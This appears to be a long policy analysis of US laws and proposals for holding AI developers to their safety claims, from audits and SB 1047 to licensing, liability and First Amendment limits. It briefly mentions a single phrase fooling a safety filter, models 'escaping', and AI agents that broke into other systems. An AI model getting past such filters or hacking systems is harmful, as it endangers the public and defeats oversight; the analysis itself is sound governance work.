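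An AI audit could mislead in the same way. An Illinois auditor might find that a company had substantially complied with its framework, and the company might tell customers that independent experts had confirmed its model was safe. In court, a developer accused of a misleading risk judgement could also argue, under the good-faith exceptions in California and Illinois, that it was reasonable to rely on a favourable report. That argument should carry little weight if the auditor had confirmed only that the tests took place, but a jury might not notice that the auditor never assessed the risk judgement itself.

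Supporters of audits can reply that readers already rely on system cards that nobody outside the company has to check. Even a narrow audit makes some lies harder, because an outsider compares the company's claims with its records and signs the result. If the auditor objects and the company publishes its claim anyway, the objection becomes evidence of what the company knew, evidence that prosecutors otherwise struggle to find. The Gujarat case also partly supports audits, because the auditors' reports were badly wrong but became much more accurate after a change in who hired them and checked their work.

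Independent audits are a convincing answer for factual statements and statements of practice, because an auditor can compare those claims with records. They are a weaker answer for risk judgements, because an auditor may endorse the company's opinion without adding any evidence. AB 1405's requirement to describe the limits of an audit would help only readers who see the report, and the law lets the client keep it private. The Illinois Act requires publication and makes the auditor describe her methods and the kind of information she reviewed. That description could show readers whether she tested the model, reviewed the reasoning behind the risk judgement or only read the company's procedures.

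## What stronger duties have been proposed?

Even a developer that passes every audit may release a dangerous model if its own framework allows it. American lawmakers, scholars and AI companies have proposed stronger duties. Some would require an executive to sign the company's safety claims, or require the company to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model. Others would make the company pay for harm regardless of what it had claimed. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. They differ most in who has to prove what, which matters because the evidence on biological uplift is often too weak to prove a model either safe or dangerous.

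### Signed certification: SB 1047

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The final text would have required a developer to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model and every year after that. The statement would have had to assess what catastrophic harm the model could enable, and the risk that the company's safety protocol, even if followed, would not prevent it. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the statement and describe the materials they had reviewed.

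That last requirement would have helped prosecutors. In the tobacco case, the judges looked for a particular person who approved a statement knowing it was false. An officer who listed a red-team report among the materials she had reviewed could hardly deny later that she had seen it.

SB 1047 also regulated conduct. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty weapons attacks and very damaging cyberattacks, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling such attacks. These duties covered a model that gave human hackers "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure, a danger that SB 53 largely leaves out. A developer's protocol had to be specific enough that an outsider could readily tell whether the company had followed it. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have found it harder to answer the Midas Project's complaint by pointing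 to ambiguous wording.

The Attorney General would still have had to prove a violation. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation, so a first violation involving $1 billion of computing could have led to a $100 million penalty. But this penalty would have applied only if the violation had harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) calls this limit the bill's most significant amendment and says that Anthropic requested it. The bill's main penalty would not have covered a false compliance statement that caused no harm or imminent threat, whereas SB 53 allows a fine for a misleading statement even if it harmed no one.

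#### The dispute over perjury

An earlier draft, recorded in the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, required developers to certify their compliance "under penalty of perjury". In California, a person commits perjury only by stating something as true while knowing it is false, so the start-up investor Y Combinator misdescribed the law when it promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model were not perjury.

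Some critics made the better objection that an ambitious prosecutor could use the threat of prison against a company. Legislators replaced the perjury clause with the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings suggests the change might not have mattered much, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and struggle to prove intent.

Financial law has had a similar rule since 2002. Chief executives of listed companies must certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under this rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. An officer who certified that a model gave no significant uplift would be even harder to convict, because she could more plausibly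 claim she believed it.

#### What survived

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. That is a reasonable worry about any computing threshold, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

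Morrison Foerster's *At the Frontier* (2025) lists transparency requirements, incident reports, whistleblower protection and civil penalties as the main parts of SB 53. SB 1047 had versions of all of these, but its signed statement, duty of reasonable care and ban on unreasonably risky releases have no equivalent in SB 53. SB 53 also has narrower incident reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a critical failure of their safeguards that demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophe. While SB 53 was going through the legislature, its author narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly analysis. If a terrorist got past a biological filter but was arrested before hurting anyone, the developer would probably have had to report it under SB 1047.

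### Approval before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make federal testing compulsory. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, using experts as skilled as sophisticated attackers. A developer would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, including the model's weights and training data, and could not release the model otherwise.

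The bill sets no pass mark. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it had found, but the developer could still release a model that did badly. The developer would have to show only that it had cooperated. A company that refused to cooperate would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, which is not much for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day.

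Federal testing would still help officials detect false statements, because they could compare their own results with a company's system card. A company that knowingly sent them doctored records could be prosecuted under the general federal law against false statements. But the testing would be classified, and the bill does not require anyone to tell the public that a published assessment was wrong.

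Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the White House has warned that regulation could hamper innovation and weaken the United States in its competition with China. Supporters of the bill can answer that the department could not refuse permission to release a model. However, the bill does not define "participate", so a developer might have to wait for slow tests to finish before releasing a model. The department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences.

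#### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a true licensing bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop qualifying models and approval to deploy each one. Developers would in effect carry the burden of proof, because they could not develop or deploy these models until the department was satisfied.

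Some decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could lose its authorisation and assets, or be forced to dissolve, which MeriTalk reports the bill calls the "corporate death penalty".

The bill responds mainly to fears of losing control of AI, but the department's rules could extend its approval stage to biological and cyber misuse. The bill's scope is hard to predict. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A lawyer could argue that some models already on sale meet that description.

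Opponents can argue that a pause in the United States would let other countries overtake it. The sponsors answer that Washington should seek international agreements and use export controls, which would work only if China agreed or could not get enough chips. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It was still in committee in November.

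No test can rule out a dangerous ability, so a licensing department that demanded certainty would approve nothing. It would instead have to decide what evidence was good enough.

### Safety cases

A safety case is one way to organise that evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case.

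The argument starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. Suppose a developer claims that, with its safeguards on, a model keeps the risk of a biological attack by a novice acceptably low. A very short version might run as follows, with invented figures:

- A novice would need the model's help with ten difficult steps. (Evidence: specialists' analysis of how such a weapon is made.)
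- The filter blocks 95% of requests for that help. (Evidence: red-team results.)
- Nobody can use the model without the filter. (Evidence: access records and a security review.)
- The remaining chance of success is below the limit the developer set in advance. (Evidence: a calculation from the other claims.)

If each request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a novice who asked each question once would get all ten answers with probability

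$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or about one in ten trillion. A good reviewer would reject this calculation. Someone who finds a single phrase that fools the filter can use it ten times, so if one determined attacker in 50 finds such a phrase, the chance is about 2%. The developer's 95% figure could be perfectly accurate and still tell the reviewer nothing about how hard the phrase is to find.

A safety case is therefore easier to challenge than a statement like "we judge the risk to be low". It also contains more factual claims for a court to examine. If the company had never carried out the security review, its opinion would contain a false statement of fact, which can create liability under *Omnicare*.

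#### Who could say no?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI endorsed part of this idea in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that AI developers would find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines concern training and models that misbehave, so they would not by themselves require an argument about bioterrorists.

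OpenAI has proposed that several of its own senior managers review each safety case, with any of them able to veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Safety would also count in the performance reviews of those responsible for the run. Giving several managers a veto is better than giving it to one, but they all work for a company that loses money when training stops.

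On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared industry standards. Developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify how to enforce this or what role governments would play. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. If members could leave at will, the body would struggle to reject a safety case from one of them.

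Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already have to justify a model's risk in writing, but they don't need the AI Office's approval before releasing it. A company reliably faces a sanction for an inadequate safety case only when someone outside the company can withhold permission, as Britain's offshore regulator can.

Even then, a safety case can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Those responsible had signed off its safety case as finished even though it listed a large share of the hazards as "open" or "unclassified". The official review, by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. He still thought the method worth keeping, but recommended renaming the documents "risk cases" so that their writers would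 look for dangers. AI developers face the same temptation to assume safety, because the people who write the safety case usually want to release the model.

### Liability and insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would let developers make their own decisions but require them to pay for certain harms even if they had been careful. He proposes this rule, known as strict liability, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Victims would still have to prove that the model contributed to their injury, but not that the developer had been negligent.

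Ordinary damages cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would cost more than everything it owns. Take an illustrative case in which every number is invented. A model has a 0.1% chance of enabling an attack that does $10 trillion of damage, and its developer has assets of $1 trillion. The expected harm to society is

$$0.001 \times \$10\text{ trillion} = \$10\text{ billion},$$

but the developer can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is

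$$0.001 \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$1\text{ billion}.$$

A safeguard that cost $3 billion and removed the risk would be an excellent investment for society and a poor one for the company.

Weil's answer is punitive damages, which exceed the victims' actual losses, for near misses. Imagine that the same model has a 5% chance of helping someone injure a few people in a failed biological attack. To make the company bear the missing $9 billion of expected harm, a court would have to set punitive damages at

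$$\frac{\$9\text{ billion}}{0.05} = \$180\text{ billion}.$$

The company's total expected cost would then be $10 billion, and it would buy the safeguard.

One objection is that nobody knows whether the 0.1% figure is right. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the award would be ten times as large and would bankrupt the company. Supporters can reply that current law effectively adds nothing for the part of a catastrophe that a company could never pay for, and that even a rough estimate would be more accurate than zero. They would also have to change the law. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and SB 1047 would have kept that limit. The US Supreme Court has held that such awards should rarely exceed nine times the victims' losses and may not punish harm to people outside the lawsuit. If the near miss had caused $50 million of losses, punitive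 damages would probably be limited to about $450 million.

Very large penalties would also give a company a strong reason to hide near misses, so Weil's scheme would need compulsory incident reports to work well. The scheme would not apply to an attack that police stop before anyone is hurt, because there would be no victim to bring a lawsuit.

#### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that a small company could not take large risks and then go bankrupt. An insurer would have a financial reason to examine a developer's safeguards and could require access to test logs as a condition of cover. It might also be able to cancel the policy of a company that had lied about its filters, although lawmakers often restrict that right to protect victims.

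Insurers have little experience to help them price an attack that has never happened, and Anthropic told its investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. American nuclear law offers a partial solution. Since 1957 it has required reactor operators to carry insurance, and operators now share liability for a large accident, up to a cap of about $16 billion. AI developers could pool money in the same way, but $16 billion would cover less than 0.2% of the damage in the example above. Insurance would be more useful for near misses, which are smaller and more frequent.

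Congress has been considering narrower liability rules. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Two other proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Both respond largely to agents that broke into other systems, so they might help victims of a hacker who used an AI agent but would do little about biological weapons.

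### A federal standard

Congress could also apply California's approach nationwide. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it has no systematic way to verify companies' claims and no minimum standard for their promises. Under SB 53, a company that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale could legally report the risk accurately and keep selling the model without reducing it, unless the company's own framework required more.

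ARI wants federal agencies to be able to set standards, update the rules and act in an emergency. It stresses updating because Congress changes laws much more slowly than California does. It also praised the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed, which would have required developers to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final Act follows SB 53 much more closely.

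The industry's case for a single national rule is partly practical. A developer releases the same model in every state, but faces different reporting deadlines in California and New York and an audit requirement only in Illinois. Each additional filing also makes a developer more likely to contradict itself by accident. Federal officials know more than state attorneys general about biological weapons and can read classified intelligence. But companies could use a national rule to get rid of stricter state laws.

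Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C. that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

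The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the summer of 2026, would give the government more power. It would require audits and incident reports, and would let the Commerce Secretary personally order a developer to suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", even one used only inside the company. It would also license the organisations that assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Under both bills the government would have to show that the danger was imminent, which would be very hard for a biological risk that might take years to materialise. A judge would better protect companies from an official who wanted to punish them for political reasons, but a secretary could act faster.

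According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senate negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Secretary could also have sent government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Wiener will be a member of the House. But on 4 December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on the main elements of a law or on whether it should displace state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only weaker state laws,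 and that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. President Trump has opposed new rules, and Democrats, with 56 of the 100 senators, could not override a veto alone.

### False words and unsafe conduct

The proposals punish different things, and a developer could satisfy one while breaking another.

| Proposal | Would it punish a false statement? | Would it punish unsafe conduct whatever the developer said? |
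|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, mainly through existing law on false filings | Yes, if the developer took an unreasonable risk |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Only through existing law on lying to the government | No, only a refusal to cooperate |
| Licensing or compulsory safety cases | Yes, if a false application can cost the company its permission | Yes, by forbidding release |
| Strict liability | No | Yes, once someone is hurt |
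| SB 53 as a national rule | Yes | Only if the developer breaks its own framework |

A developer could accurately announce that its new model would help terrorists make a known biological weapon, and then sell it without safeguards. If the developer's framework allowed this, SB 53 would do little about it, because the company told the truth. A licensing authority could stop the sale, and victims could sue under strict liability after an attack.

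Suppose another developer fabricates a biological trial to support a reassuring claim about a model that turns out to be harmless. Strict liability would not apply, because nobody was hurt, but SB 53 would. A licensing authority would also have good reason to punish the lie, since it would rely on the same company's evidence when deciding whether to approve its next model.

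## What limits the power of states and regulators?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far a state can force a company to speak. California can probably make an AI developer publish its test results, but it may not be able to make the developer publish an opinion about risk, which is the part of a system card that most readers act on. The federal government is also trying to override state AI laws. The officials who enforce those laws need specialists to assess the evidence, some of which is secret.

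### When a state can make a company speak

A court reviewing a disclosure law first decides how strict to be with the state. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of review, including strict and intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising, and requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

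The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under this test, a state can compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Some judges would apply the test only to disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

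A law requiring an accurate disclosure can still fail in court if the subject is controversial. California required some pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

Courts have since disagreed about whether a scientific dispute makes a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let the city of Berkeley require a notice in phone shops about radiation from phones carried in a pocket. But courts later blocked cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. A state that made developers print "this model may help people build biological weapons" would face the same objection.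 Developers could cite the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, whose results were compatible with no uplift.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about posts in each. Omitting or misstating required information risked penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. The trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports were probably not commercial speech and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny.

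The court did not rule out all disclosure requirements. X had not appealed over the separate duty to publish its terms of service. According to *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, the court suggested that the state could have asked a company whether it moderated certain categories of speech, without requiring the company to define those categories publicly.

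A few weeks earlier, the Ninth Circuit had blocked a California requirement that businesses report on how their online services might expose children to harmful content. AEI, a think tank, quotes the court's objection that the law "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". SB 53 does not require developers to judge anyone else's speech, so that objection fits it poorly. But the court also objected that businesses had to "opine on" a risk, and that objection could be a problem for SB 53.

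### Test results and opinions about risk

The closest precedent is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a Ninth Circuit ruling of 9 November 2026 on two California climate laws. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court let California require large companies to report the greenhouse gases they emit directly and those from the energy they buy. It treated these figures as commercial speech and upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny. But it found that the state probably could not require companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers.

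Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the other law, which would have made companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue report publicly every two years on their climate-related financial risks. The court found this requirement probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to make predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgements. One of the three judges would have blocked all the emissions reporting too, so different judges could block even a duty to publish facts.

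A duty to publish test results looks much like the emissions duty that survived. If a state required a developer to report how many harmful requests its model refused, the developer would be giving figures about its own product. Those figures are also more closely tied to a sale than emissions figures are, because customers are buying the model itself.

A duty to state whether a model poses a catastrophic risk looks more like the climate-risk reporting requirement, because the answer is a prediction about which competent people disagree. A developer could also argue that the danger of AI has become a political dispute, citing David Sacks and Dario Amodei as evidence.

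SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. California could argue that each developer makes the assessment under its own framework, so the summary only reports that the developer reached a certain conclusion. This argument is reasonable, but the trial judge in *X Corp.* reasoned similarly about existing policies and the Ninth Circuit reversed him. The duty to publish conclusions about risk could therefore be upheld or struck down, while the duty to publish test results would probably survive a challenge.

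This makes one of Senator Wiener's concessions look better. He dropped a requirement that developers explain their results, and that requirement would have been easy to challenge under the First Amendment.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask developers for facts and to avoid compelling them to state judgements. This would limit what readers learn, but much of what reviewers found missing from system cards is factual. To help readers judge the risk for themselves, a state could require developers to disclose how many people took part in a trial, how humans scored on the same test, how much computing power the testers used and what access outside evaluators had.

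The ban on false statements is easier to defend under the First Amendment than the duty to publish, because the ban does not force anyone to speak and the amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. It does protect some lies outside commercial speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. A state could therefore punish a false claim in a system card published with a product more easily than one in a chief executive's essay.

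#### xAI's challenge

No developer appears to have sued over SB 53 by early December 2026. The nearest challenge is xAI's suit against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block that law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) excerpts his ruling at length. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test, which is easier for a law to pass. He also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had produced more evidence.

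The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. According to Atkins (2026), the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A win for California would help defend a duty to publish test results, but it would help less with a duty to publish a risk judgement, because AB 2013 mainly requires facts about data.

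### Can Washington displace state law?

Federal law can override state law (known as preemption), but a president normally cannot do this alone. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to promote a single national policy on AI. The following month, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the task force planned to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal.

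Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the task force's effort with airline deregulation, where Congress stopped the states from regulating fares and routes. The task force has no such statute to rely on and has to persuade judges to block state AI laws, so developers must obey SB 53 in the meantime.

The Justice Department joined its first prominent case in April 2026, when xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the department argued that the law itself required and authorised discrimination by race and sex. That argument would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination.

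xAI's own argument about interstate commerce could apply to SB 53. The company complained that Colorado's law covered any AI system that affected a single resident, wherever the developer was based. SB 53 likewise influences how a developer describes a model it releases worldwide. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. Effects outside California are therefore not enough to defeat a state law.

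#### The FTC's proposed statement

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement based on its power to stop deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that customers expect an AI system to give the best answer it can, so a company deceives them if it quietly steers the answers towards some other goal, even to obey state law (National Law Review, 2026). A state law that required such deception would conflict with the federal ban, which might override it. Companies could avoid the problem with a clear and prominent disclosure.

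The FTC aimed mainly at Colorado's law, and its argument does little to undermine laws about safety statements. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to tell the public more, which is close to the remedy the FTC itself suggests, and don't require them to alter a model's answers. The argument would be stronger against a state law that required a secret biological filter, but a filter that openly refuses a request misleads nobody. The FTC's proposal only describes how the agency would use its own powers, and a court would still have to decide whether any state law was invalid.

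#### The states and the new Congress

State officials from both parties have resisted preemption. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress to drop a proposal in a defence bill that would override state AI laws, arguing that states need to be able to respond to new dangers (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Bonta's examples were scams, mental illness and sexual roleplay with children, so the letter is weak evidence of what the states think about regulating weapons risks, where federal officials have a better claim to expertise.

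Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, for three years, stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later introduced the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's wording might have blocked California's SB 53 but not the state's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every kind of business.

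The November elections made it much less likely that Congress will bar state AI laws. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) notes that Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Democrats have. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) adds that the executive order and the task force survive the election, since neither depended on new legislation. In 2027, state laws will most likely stay in force while the federal government keeps challenging them in court.

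The new majorities can investigate without passing a law. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January they can back such requests with subpoenas, which could also cover the evidence behind a claim about biological weapons.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

Developers have to keep some of their evidence secret because it would help attackers. xAI claims that California is unconstitutionally taking its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). LawAI, a research institute, calls provisions that protect trade secrets a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of such claims but may also weaken transparency.

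Redaction can also hide weak evidence. Suppose a developer reports that specialists found no significant uplift and removes the details for biosecurity reasons. Readers cannot tell whether the missing page contains a recipe for a toxin or shows that three specialists spent one afternoon with the model. SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions, but that may not help, because they can keep the explanation vague for the same reasons.

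Legislators could narrow the problem by listing facts that developers may not redact. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many people took part in a trial, how long they worked or whether the developer left out any results. Knowing these facts helps a reader a good deal in judging how far to trust the conclusion.

If details are too dangerous to publish, a judge in a lawsuit can restrict the documents to the lawyers and named experts. In US criminal trials that involve classified information, a judge can let the government replace a secret document with an unclassified summary, if the defendant can still make a fair case. A judge could take the same approach to a test report and have a neutral biologist confirm that the summary is accurate.

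Biologists have already tried expert review of dangerous research. In 2011 two teams altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A panel of outside experts that advises the US government read the unpublished papers and recommended leaving out important details. After seeing revised versions in March 2012, the panel supported publishing both, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. A similar panel could publish its vote on a developer's risk judgement without publishing the evidence. A split vote would show readers that a confident claim was open to dispute.

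State officials would need federal help to read classified information about weapons, because only the federal government can grant the necessary security clearances. A state attorney general might therefore have to ask for help from an administration that opposes state AI laws. The federal centre that tests AI models is the most natural partner, but its position is uncertain. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence.

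### Who would check the evidence?

Regulators also need enough skilled people to question what developers send them. The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face covered only one incident and took three people six days at OpenAI. A regulator checking every major system card would have to do work on that scale several times a year, and would need biologists and chemists as well as computer scientists.

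The European Commission set up the European AI Office in 2024 to do part of the job of holding AI developers to account. It planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. But only one of the office's five units was devoted to AI safety, and the others had work such as promoting AI research and innovation. The office therefore has far fewer people available to question a claim about bioweapons than the total suggests, although the Commission can also appoint outside experts.

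New York is creating two bodies. Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains that the unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations. A separate office in the Department of Financial Services will have power to make detailed rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office might use this power to specify what a risk assessment summary must contain.

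The size and budget of the ASSET Unit are unclear. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the office was still looking for lawyers to staff it in late November. The unit will also handle scams, data privacy, chatbots used by children and faked intimate images. Victims already complain about these problems, so a small team could easily spend most of its time on them and little on a disputed test of a model's biological abilities.

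California assigned SB 53 to two existing offices, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General's Office. It is unclear how many people at either office work on the law, or whether any of them could assess an uplift trial. A dispute over a threshold such as CB-2 would require different experts than the Attorney General's current case against OpenAI does.

Attorneys general can make up for some of this by working together. Mondaq describes how they form coalitions to coordinate investigations and share information, as they have done over data breaches. A dozen states could pay for one good panel of biologists that none of them would hire alone. More states may also be willing to join. Thirteen new attorneys general take office in January 2027, and Legal 500 reports that some campaigned on consumer issues such as AI safety.

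### Do penalties make companies say less?

A company that can be punished for false statements has a reason to say less, or to speak so vaguely that nobody can prove it wrong. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model gives novices no significant help with biological weapons. If it publishes that figure and the evidence for it, a prosecutor can test the claim, but if it writes only "we take biological risks seriously", there is almost nothing to test. The vague statement keeps the company out of trouble but leaves out information that readers could have used.

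Buyers' suspicion of silence can push sellers to disclose evidence, but only if buyers know that the evidence exists and notice that it is missing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if a seller cannot lie and buyers know it has evidence, buyers will treat silence as a bad sign. Sellers with good results then publish them, which makes the remaining silence look worse, until nearly everyone discloses. Few people, however, would notice that an AI developer had stopped reporting one of its virology tests.

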